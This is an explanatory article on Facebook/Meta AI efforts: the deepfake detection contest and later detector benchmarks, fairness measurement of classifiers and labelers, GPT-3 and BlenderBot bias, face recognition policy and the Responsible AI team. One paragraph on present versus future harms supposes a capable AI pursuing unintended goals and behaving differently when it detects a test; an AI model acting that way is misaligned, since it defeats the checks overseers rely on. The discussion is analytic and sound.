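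The detectors did worse on internet videos because they failed to generalize. A detector trained on a few kinds of fakes can learn the flaws of the programs that made them, or the habits of the people who filmed the clips, and neither helps much with other videos. The contest results cannot separate these causes because the internet videos differed from the actors' clips in many ways at once.

Dolhansky and colleagues were more optimistic, arguing that training on their dataset helps models detect real deepfakes because models that did better on the actors' clips also tended to do better on the internet videos. This pattern holds across thousands of submissions, many of which were no better than guessing, but not among the five winners. Of those, NTechLab had the best score on the actors' clips and the worst on the internet videos.

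Most of the winners used EfficientNet, an image-recognition network that they fine-tuned on the contest data. Several, including Seferbekov, also hid parts of faces during training so that the network could not rely on a single feature such as the mouth. NTechLab blended pairs of training images, and The Medics combined seven models, three of which analyzed motion across frames. None of the winners used digital forensics, such as checking for the noise pattern that a camera's sensor leaves in a picture. Meta suggested that such methods either did not help or were not widely used by contestants. It also recommended adding context and information about a video's origin, much as Pesenti had.

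### From a contest score to a platform

Half of the contest videos were fake, but on a real platform almost all videos are genuine. Suppose there are 1,000 deepfakes among a million videos, and a detector correctly classifies 65% of each kind. It catches about 650 deepfakes and wrongly flags about 350,000 genuine videos, so about one in 540 flagged videos is a deepfake. Even a detector that is right 99% of the time would flag about ten genuine videos for every deepfake it caught.

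Dolhansky and colleagues recognized this problem, and thought that deepfakes might be rarer than one video in a million. They proposed a measure called weighted precision:

wP = TP / (TP + α × FP)

TP is the number of deepfakes the detector catches, and FP is the number of genuine videos it wrongly flags. The weight α is the ratio of genuine videos to deepfakes on the platform, divided by the same ratio in the test set. On a test set that is half fake, the 65% detector has an ordinary precision of 65%. With α at 100, the value the researchers used, its precision falls to 1.8%. In the example of a million videos, α is 999 and precision is 0.19%, which means about one in 540 flagged videos is a deepfake.

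Facebook could avoid some of these false alarms by raising the threshold, but the model would then miss more deepfakes. At a threshold where the winning model caught only a tenth of the deepfakes among internet videos, 98% of its flags were correct. With α at 100, that share falls to about 33%.

Schroepfer told Kahn (2020), in *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes*, that an imperfect detector could still deter less skilled people and reduce human reviewers' work. It would only save reviewers work if Facebook first narrowed down the videos, perhaps to those that users had reported. Seferbekov had to publish the winning code. Schroepfer said Facebook would probably borrow ideas from it but would not use the code itself, partly because people could study it to learn how to fool it. Releasing PyTorch openly did not have this drawback.

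### Criticism of the contest

The top five scores differed by less than 0.01. Yuhang Lu and Touradj Ebrahimi, of the Swiss university EPFL, argued in *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations* (2023) that the rankings were unreliable because removing a few fakes or blurring the clips slightly more could have changed the order. They are probably right, and the order mattered to the contestants, since Seferbekov won $500,000 by a margin of 0.0004. But small changes to the test could not explain the difference of about 0.5 between the models' scores on actors and on internet videos.

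Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after Deepfake Detection Challenge* complained that the contest had produced few lessons anyone could act on. ID R&D (2020), a biometrics company whose entries came sixth and eighth, said that Facebook had made the test harder than real life by shrinking videos and reducing their frame rates, and that detection was much more accurate on normal video. The company was turning its own detector into a product, so it had a reason to say this. The contest results also count against its explanation, because the winners did well on the actors' clips even though Facebook had altered most of those too.

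Another objection is that the contest ignored crude edits. In May 2019 a video of Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, spread on Facebook. Someone had slowed it down to make her seem drunk or drugged. The edit required no AI, so a perfect deepfake detector would not have caught it. Facebook left the video up. According to Nextgov's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Rethinking Deepfakes*, Zuckerberg said the company's real mistake was taking more than a day to flag it, although fact-checkers had needed only an hour. He wanted to define deepfakes narrowly, because otherwise people could demand the removal of any interview whose editing they disliked.

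Facebook's January 2020 policy followed that reasoning. It banned videos in which AI made people appear to say words they had not said, if the change would probably mislead an average viewer. It exempted parody, satire, and edits that only cut or reordered words. The policy therefore still allowed the Pelosi video, and Facebook left such cases to fact-checkers. Zuckerberg's worry about removals was reasonable, but the harm a misleading video does is not determined by the software that made it.

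### The winners and skin tone

Facebook researchers Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021) tested whether the winning models worked equally well for everyone in *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*. They used 4,945 clips from the hidden set that showed actors in Casual Conversations, a Facebook dataset with labels for age, gender and apparent skin tone. The skin tone labels use the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest).

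All five models had a higher log loss on the darkest skin type than on the lightest. Seferbekov's model had the widest gap, with 0.147 for type I and 0.265 for type VI. The errors did not rise steadily with darker skin, since the same model scored 0.148 for type IV.

The researchers also found 38 genuine videos that all five models had labeled as fake. Half of these showed people with the two darkest skin types, who make up only about a third of Casual Conversations. The sample is small, but if a platform used such a detector, people with dark skin might more often have to prove that their videos were real.

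Facebook had deliberately hired a diverse group of actors, but this alone was not enough. Hazirbas and colleagues suggested that other parts of the contest data may have been less balanced, and noted that contestants had no skin-tone labels to check their models against.

### Detectors since the contest

By November 2020 Facebook was using its own detector, which combined eight EfficientNet models trained on the contest data. When the company found a new kind of deepfake, it tried to keep the detector up to date by generating many similar examples and training on those, according to Meta's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020). This should help detect other deepfakes made with the same method, but only after someone has caught one. Facebook did not say how accurate the system was. The next year its researchers and Michigan State University announced a detector meant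 to recognize deepfakes made with methods it had never encountered. It was 70% accurate on a key benchmark, according to Fortune (2021).

Detectors did worse in later tests on videos that people had actually shared. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected material that users of social media and of a free detection service had flagged as suspicious in 2024. Three open-source video detectors had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96 on the datasets their creators used, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on the new videos. The best commercial tool was 78% accurate. The researchers estimated that trained analysts would get at least 90% right, based on how often their own labelers agreed. People tend to flag videos that are hard to judge, so detectors might do better on an ordinary sample of deepfakes.

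The gap between open and commercial tools can be small. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes a simple open method that reached 81% accuracy on the images in the same collection, compared with 82% for the best commercial tool.

Political videos were even harder to classify. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial tools on 173 videos from social media, and the most accurate got 77% right. About 82% of the videos were fake, so labeling every one fake would have been more accurate. Most of the videos were low-resolution, which weakens ID R&D's argument that shrinking the contest videos made the test unrealistic.

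By 2026, video generators could create whole scenes, so many fakes no longer involved swapping a face. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent generators to make 2,420 clips of people speaking in public, and added 271 genuine ones. Nine research detectors scored AUCs of 0.76 to 0.94 on a benchmark of altered faces, but only 0.44 to 0.70 on these clips. People recognized only 53% of the fakes, though they watched without sound. These are laboratory clips, and the detectors were trained on older face manipulations, so the test does not measure the best commercial tools.

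Generalization can be uneven. When the researchers retrained one detector on clips from a single generator, HunyuanVideo, its AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.96 on Google's Veo 3.1 but fell from 0.71 to 0.70 on Kling 3.0. Training it on clips from another generator, LTX, lowered its average score. Newer examples can help a lot, but it is hard to predict which ones will. Pesenti fairly describes this as an arms race.

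Raza (2026) argues in *The Deepfakes We Missed* that the field has been preparing for the wrong threat. Of 389 papers on detecting particular kinds of deepfake, 71% dealt with videos of public figures, but much of the harm has come from fake intimate images and scam calls that use cloned voices. Raza counts Facebook's contest among the benchmarks that encouraged this focus. That is only partly fair, because Facebook filmed unknown actors in everyday settings to represent attacks on private people. However, the contest data did not cover intimate images, and cloned voices did not count in its scoring.

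### Labels and provenance

Meta has since moved from removing deepfakes toward labeling them. In February 2024 the Oversight Board criticized the 2020 policy as incoherent because it covered invented speech in AI-edited videos but left out invented actions and edits made without AI. That spring Meta announced that it would label AI-made video, audio and images, and would stop removing videos solely for breaking the manipulated-media rule. It would still remove manipulated content that broke other rules, such as those against bullying or voter interference.

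The labels depended mainly on provenance markers that other companies' AI tools add to their output, and on users disclosing realistic AI-made video and audio, as Meta required. Meta was also working on classifiers for content without markers. Early on, the markers caused false alarms. Photographers complained that Meta had labeled real photographs "Made with AI" after minor retouching, and the company changed the wording to "AI info".

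Bosworth has doubts about this approach. In an interview described in The Decoder's *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth thinks people will get used to deepfakes*, he argued that almost anything digital can be reproduced, so people could subvert marks meant to identify content as genuine or AI-made. Someone who wants to deceive can also use software that adds no mark. Lin and colleagues warn that labels could then make matters worse by leading people to trust misleading videos that lack them.

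## Fairness, bias and the responsible use of AI

Pesenti thought the AI field should be working on faults like those of the deepfake detectors that did worst on people with the darkest skin. In May 2020 he wrote on Twitter that Elon Musk had no idea what he was talking about when he discussed AI, and that researchers were nowhere near matching human intelligence. When Turck asked about the quarrel a few weeks later, Pesenti said that talk of computers taking over the world made people forget the problems they already had. He said that cars needed reliable AI before they went on the road, and that automated moderation had to be fair to everyone.

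### Present harms and distant dangers

Pesenti argues that bias and fragility in AI systems deserve attention first because they do harm now, while human-level AI is more than a decade away. He says that working on them will also protect people against "potential side effects in the far future".

In July 2020, as VentureBeat noted, several news outlets reported evidence of present harm at Pesenti's own company: Instagram's moderation algorithm was 50% more likely to disable the accounts of Black users than those of white users. His forecast of when machines would match people had weaker support. He admitted that nobody had a good idea of when that would happen, and AI has advanced so quickly since 2020 that his timetable is much harder to defend. Even a correct forecast would not settle which problems to work on first, because some take so long to solve that people have to start early.

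The second step does not follow from the first. If a classifier wrongly removes posts written in one dialect, people can find the errors by checking a sample. A far more capable system might pass every such check and still do harm, because it pursues a goal its designers did not intend or behaves differently when it detects a test. Making error rates fairer across groups would not help with either problem. Some current work would still help, since people will also need to understand and control more powerful systems, and companies that test carefully now may keep doing so. This supports a weaker claim than Pesenti's, that work on present harms helps with some later dangers but others need work of their own.

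Pesenti told Turck that intelligence is "by nature biased", because it draws quick conclusions from incomplete information, and that the task is to decide which biases are acceptable. He was using "bias" to mean both unfairness and the assumptions every learning system needs to get from the examples it has seen to new ones, which researchers also call bias. Needing such assumptions doesn't mean a system must treat some groups of people worse than others. But his point about choosing does apply to fairness, since a system that treats two groups equally by one measure will often treat them unequally by another.

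In June 2021 Facebook (2021) presented five "pillars" of responsible AI: privacy and security, fairness and inclusion, robustness and safety, transparency and control, and accountability and governance. Most of these were on the list Pesenti had given Turck a year earlier. Facebook also had a way to measure whether it was meeting its fairness goal.

### How Fairness Flow compares groups

Fairness Flow is an internal software toolkit that Facebook launched in 2018. According to Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021), an engineer gives it a model's predictions, the correct labels, each person's group (by age or gender, for instance) and sampling weights, which correct for some items being more likely than others to be sampled. For each group, the toolkit calculates the number of examples, how accurately the model classifies or ranks them, and whether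 its predictions are too high or too low. It also reports how statistically reliable the differences between groups are.

Facebook distinguished model bias from label bias. Model bias occurs when a model systematically overestimates or underestimates an outcome for one group, or applies a different standard to that group. Label bias occurs when the people who label the training data apply different standards to different groups. A model that perfectly reproduces biased labels can look accurate, so engineers need to test for both kinds of bias.

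Comparing false positive rates between groups can be a misleading test of a model's fairness. Suppose two groups each publish 100 harmless posts that look a bit like bullying, and a classifier wrongly removes 20 from each group. The first group also publishes 900 birthday greetings and the second publishes 9,900, none of which the classifier removes. The false positive rate is 2% for the first group and 0.2% for the second, even though the classifier's error rate on the difficult posts is the same for both.

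Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, therefore recommended looking at posts that score close to the threshold. If 90% of such posts from one group really break the rules but only 70% of those from another do, the system is removing the second group's posts on weaker evidence. The paper, by a team at Facebook, derives the best threshold from the relative cost of the two kinds of error:

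threshold = 1 / (1 + r)

Here r is the harm of a false negative divided by the harm of a false positive. If wrongly removing a post is ten times worse than missing a violation, r is 0.1 and the system should remove only posts that are at least 91% likely to violate the rules. If each kind of error is equally harmful for every group, the same threshold should apply to every group, even if one group breaks the rules more often. People have to choose r when they design the product and write its policies, because it can't be derived from the data. In choosing it they decide which errors are acceptable, much as Pesenti said they must.

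Pesenti also told Turck that engineers should train systems to "optimize for de-biasing themselves". Bakalar and colleagues at Facebook disagreed. They thought building a fairness target into training was often unwise, because it could hide a problem's cause, such as missing data, and make the model less accurate. Pesenti was answering a question about chatbots and the team was writing about classifiers, so both could be right.

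### Testing the labelers

Facebook tested for label bias by comparing ordinary labelers' decisions with experts' decisions. It used signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1940s and 1950s for tasks such as reading radar screens. In this theory, each post gives a labeler an impression of how bad it is. The impressions from harmless posts form one bell curve, and those from violating posts form another with the same width but a higher average. The labeler flags every post whose impression is stronger than a cutoff.

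The hit rate H is the share of violating posts that labelers flag, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless posts they flag. The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 0.99. Two numbers then describe the labelers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The distance between the two curves is d′, and a larger value means that the labelers can tell the posts apart more easily. The cutoff's position, measured from the midpoint between the curves, is c. A negative c means that the labelers flag posts readily.

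| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group's posts | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Second group's posts | 0.93 | 0.31 | 1.48 | −0.50 | 1.97 | −0.49 |

In this invented example, the labelers find both groups' posts about equally hard to judge but flag the second group's more readily. They catch more of the second group's violations but also wrongly flag nearly twice the share of its harmless posts. This difference would be hard to see from accuracy alone, because on an even mix of violating and harmless posts, the labelers would be 84% accurate for the first group and 81% for the second.

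A lower cutoff is not always unfair, because it also matters how often each group breaks the rules. If p is the share of a group's posts that are violating, the odds that a post exactly at the cutoff is violating are:

odds = p / (1 − p) × e^(d′c)

If 10% of the posts in each group break the rules, a post at the cutoff has about a 10% chance of breaking them in the first group and a 4% chance in the second, so the labelers are requiring less evidence against the second group. But if about 23% of the second group's posts break the rules, the chance is about 10% in both groups, and the labelers are applying the same standard of evidence.

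Bakalar and colleagues acknowledged other limits of the method. Two bell curves describe the posts badly if many are truly ambiguous. A low d′ might mean that a group's posts are hard to judge, or that labelers rush through them because they do not care about that group. Facebook also rarely collected information on users' race, religion or sexual orientation, and the team said it lacked the data to analyze some groups. The reported gap in the rate of disabled accounts on Instagram does not prove that the system applied a stricter standard to one group, but Facebook could not rule that out without some way of estimating users' race.

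### Voluntary checks and expert labels

Facebook's civil rights audit, which the civil liberties advocate Laura Murphy led for two years, ended in July 2020. The auditors found that Facebook had used Fairness Flow only a limited number of times. During India's 2019 general elections, for example, the company used it to check whether a model that flagged political content for reviewers worked across languages and regions. If the model had underestimated political content in one language, that language would have had too few reviewers. The auditors did not have full access to these pilot programs and would not vouch for their effectiveness. They wanted fairness checks to be "mandatory (not voluntary)" for every team building models, along with regular tests of existing models.

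Eight months later, Fairness Flow was still optional. Facebook said it hoped to require comprehensive assessments eventually but first needed tools that worked for more kinds of products. That was a reasonable excuse for models the toolkit could not analyze, but Facebook could already have required its use on ordinary classifiers, including many that moderated posts.

Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told VentureBeat that "garbage in, garbage out" still applied, because the toolkit could only confirm that a model's bad results matched its bad data. He was worried about Facebook's reliance on "ground truth", the labels it treats as correct. If mostly men click on ads for technology jobs, a model that shows those ads mostly to men is accurate, and Cook thought Facebook's standard would allow it. His criticism of the data was a little unfair, because Facebook did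 check ordinary labels against experts' labels. His objection about job ads is stronger. Bakalar and colleagues would probably have called it a question of product design, which comparing error rates cannot answer.

Os Keyes, of the University of Washington, asked where Facebook's experts came from and why labelers in Dubai, Germany and Kosovo should agree on one correct answer. Facebook acknowledged that expert labels could also be biased, but it still measured other labelers against them. Keyes also mocked the company for adopting an old idea and not making "everyone do the thing".

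Researchers also disagreed about how much of AI's bias came from data. In June 2020, after a photo-sharpening tool turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a white man, LeCun attributed the tool's bias to the pictures used to train it. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected that AI's harms were not only a matter of data. VentureBeat reported that Pesenti apologized for how the conversation had escalated and said it was important to listen to people's experiences.

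### Hao's investigation

Pesenti had complained that speculation about the future distracted people from present harms. In *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, Hao (2021) argued that work on bias had distracted Facebook from greater harms. Her article was about Facebook's leadership and the team that became Responsible AI, not about Pesenti.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had helped spread machine learning through Facebook's products, started the team in 2018 to study how the company's algorithms affected society. Its early ideas included hiding extreme comments by default. Former employees told Hao that such work struggled for support because it did not help Facebook grow. That September, three weeks after Donald Trump accused technology companies of bias against conservatives, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela to discuss bias in moderation. Bias became the team's top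 priority, and its budget and staff grew. Nobody assigned it to change the recommendation systems, which promoted whatever kept people engaged, including misinformation.

Hao also found that Facebook employees disagreed about what fairness meant. Under the Responsible AI team's guidance, a fair model should flag more posts from whichever group, conservatives or liberals, posted more misinformation. The policy team under Joel Kaplan instead wanted models to affect conservatives no more than liberals. A former researcher said the policy team had blocked a medical misinformation detector that reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, and that the change the team demanded would have made the detector useless. This is a good example of Pesenti's problem of choosing an acceptable bias, because the outcome depends heavily on who chooses.

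Facebook denied that it had worked on bias to protect its growth or prepare for regulation, and said it had created the team "because it was the right thing to do". It said other teams dealt with misinformation in their own parts of the platform. Kaplan's spokesperson said news outlets had mischaracterized individual incidents, and declined to comment on the record about the misinformation models. On Twitter, LeCun accused Hao of factual errors and "incorrect assumptions of ill intent", blamed American polarization on cable news and talk radio, and pointed to Facebook's work on detecting hate speech in Burmese and other languages (The Next Web, 2021). Pesenti does not appear to have replied publicly.

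LeCun mostly defended Facebook's efforts to find bad posts, but Hao mainly criticized the algorithms that spread them. Hao has strong evidence that leaders steered the team toward working on bias. It is less clear that this took effort away from work on misinformation, because the team had few resources before it took up bias and might have stayed small without it.

### GPT-3 and BlenderBot

In July 2020 Pesenti applied his principle to GPT-3, an unusually large language model for its time, which the competitor OpenAI had begun making available to selected developers. He posted tweets that GPT-3 had generated when prompted with single words such as "Jews" and "women". He called the model "unsafe due to harmful biases" and wanted more progress on responsible AI before anyone put such models into production, according to AIhub.

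Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he shared these concerns. He said OpenAI was starting with a closed test partly to review safety before a full launch, and had added a toxicity filter that was on by default, as Axios' *The continuing problem of AI bias* reported. OpenAI had already reported in its own paper that GPT-3 associated Black people with consistently low sentiment.

A few selected tweets show that a model can produce hateful text but not how often it does. Even rare failures matter in a widely used product. If one answer in 10,000 is hateful, a service that gives a million answers a day produces 100 hateful ones. Pesenti's warning was fair, and Altman's reply was too, if OpenAI used the test period to find and fix such problems.

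Facebook had released its own chatbot, BlenderBot, that April. It had learned partly from conversations on Reddit, and Pesenti told Turck that "you cannot really control" what such bots say. He called BlenderBot interesting for research but not ready for products, and advised against training a commercial bot on Reddit. This was consistent with his objection to putting GPT-3 in products. But his commitment to openness made his distinction between research and products harder to enforce. Facebook let anyone download BlenderBot, so it could not stop people from using it in ways Pesenti thought unwise, whereas OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and could filter its output or cut off a customer.

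Meta tested the distinction again in August 2022, two months after Pesenti left, by putting BlenderBot 3 on a public website. Meyer (2022) reported that the chatbot soon repeated antisemitic tropes and denied that Trump had lost the 2020 election. Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, called the offensive answers painful but said that researchers needed public demonstrations to improve such systems. She said users had flagged 0.11% of its answers as inappropriate. The true share was probably higher, since many people do not flag anything.

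### The face recognition shutdown

On November 2, 2021, Pesenti announced that Facebook would stop recognizing faces in photos and videos and delete more than a billion people's face templates. A template is a list of numbers that a neural network calculates from pictures of someone's face. The system compared faces in new photos with stored templates to suggest whom to tag and to name people in descriptions for blind users. Pesenti said that Facebook had to weigh such uses against growing public concern, especially as regulators had not yet set clear rules. Facebook also had legal reasons to stop, since a judge had approved a $650 million settlement earlier that year with Illinois users who said the company had collected their face data without consent.

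This was a different kind of decision from fixing a biased model. Bakalar and colleagues had noted that critics objected on ethical grounds even to face recognition systems that worked accurately for many groups. Improving accuracy would have addressed complaints about errors but made strangers easier to identify.

Critics soon pointed out that Facebook was keeping DeepFace, the model that calculated the templates. Deleting the templates did remove a huge database that someone could have misused. But with the model and people's photos, the company could build new templates whenever it chose. Meta also said the decision did not cover its future metaverse products.

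Meta brought face recognition back in October 2024 to catch scam ads that used celebrities' pictures. When its systems flag an ad as a possible scam, they compare the face in it with the celebrity's profile photos. Meta also began testing video selfies to help people recover locked accounts, and extended both uses to Britain and the European Union in 2025. The company says it deletes the face data after each comparison. These uses fit Pesenti's announcement fairly well, because he had defended face recognition for narrow purposes such as verifying identity and preventing fraud.

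Smart glasses are harder to reconcile with it. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was planning a feature, known internally as Name Tag, that would let people wearing its glasses identify others and get information about them. Meta was considering limits, such as recognizing only people the wearer was connected to on its platforms or who had public accounts. The company said it was still thinking through its options. A user who unlocks an account with a selfie chooses the check, but a passer-by may not know that the glasses are identifying them.

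### What became of the Responsible AI team

When Meta broke up its central AI organization in June 2022, it moved the Responsible AI team to a social impact group. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had disbanded the team. Most of its members went to the division that built generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would keep working on responsible development and that it wanted them closer to the products. Working more closely with product teams could make it easier to fix problems early, but the people checking the products would then work for the division that had to ship them.

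Some fairness work continued. In January 2023 Meta (2023) described efforts to prevent bias in how its systems deliver ads, a problem close to Cook's example of job ads. Under a June 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta had to build a system for housing ads that compares the people who have seen an ad with the larger audience eligible to see it. If the two groups differ too much by sex or estimated race, the system changes how the ad competes for further viewers. An outside reviewer checked the results, and the agreement was to last until June 2026. The civil rights auditors had asked for mandatory checks on every model, but this requirement covered only housing ads and took a lawsuit to obtain.

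In 2025 Meta's public statements about bias again focused on politics. When it released its Llama 4 models that April, it said leading language models had historically leaned left and that it wanted its own to present both sides of contentious issues. In August it settled a lawsuit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false claims its chatbot had made about him, and made him an adviser on political bias in AI. NPR reported in May that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the privacy and social risks of product changes. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still assess new and complex issues.
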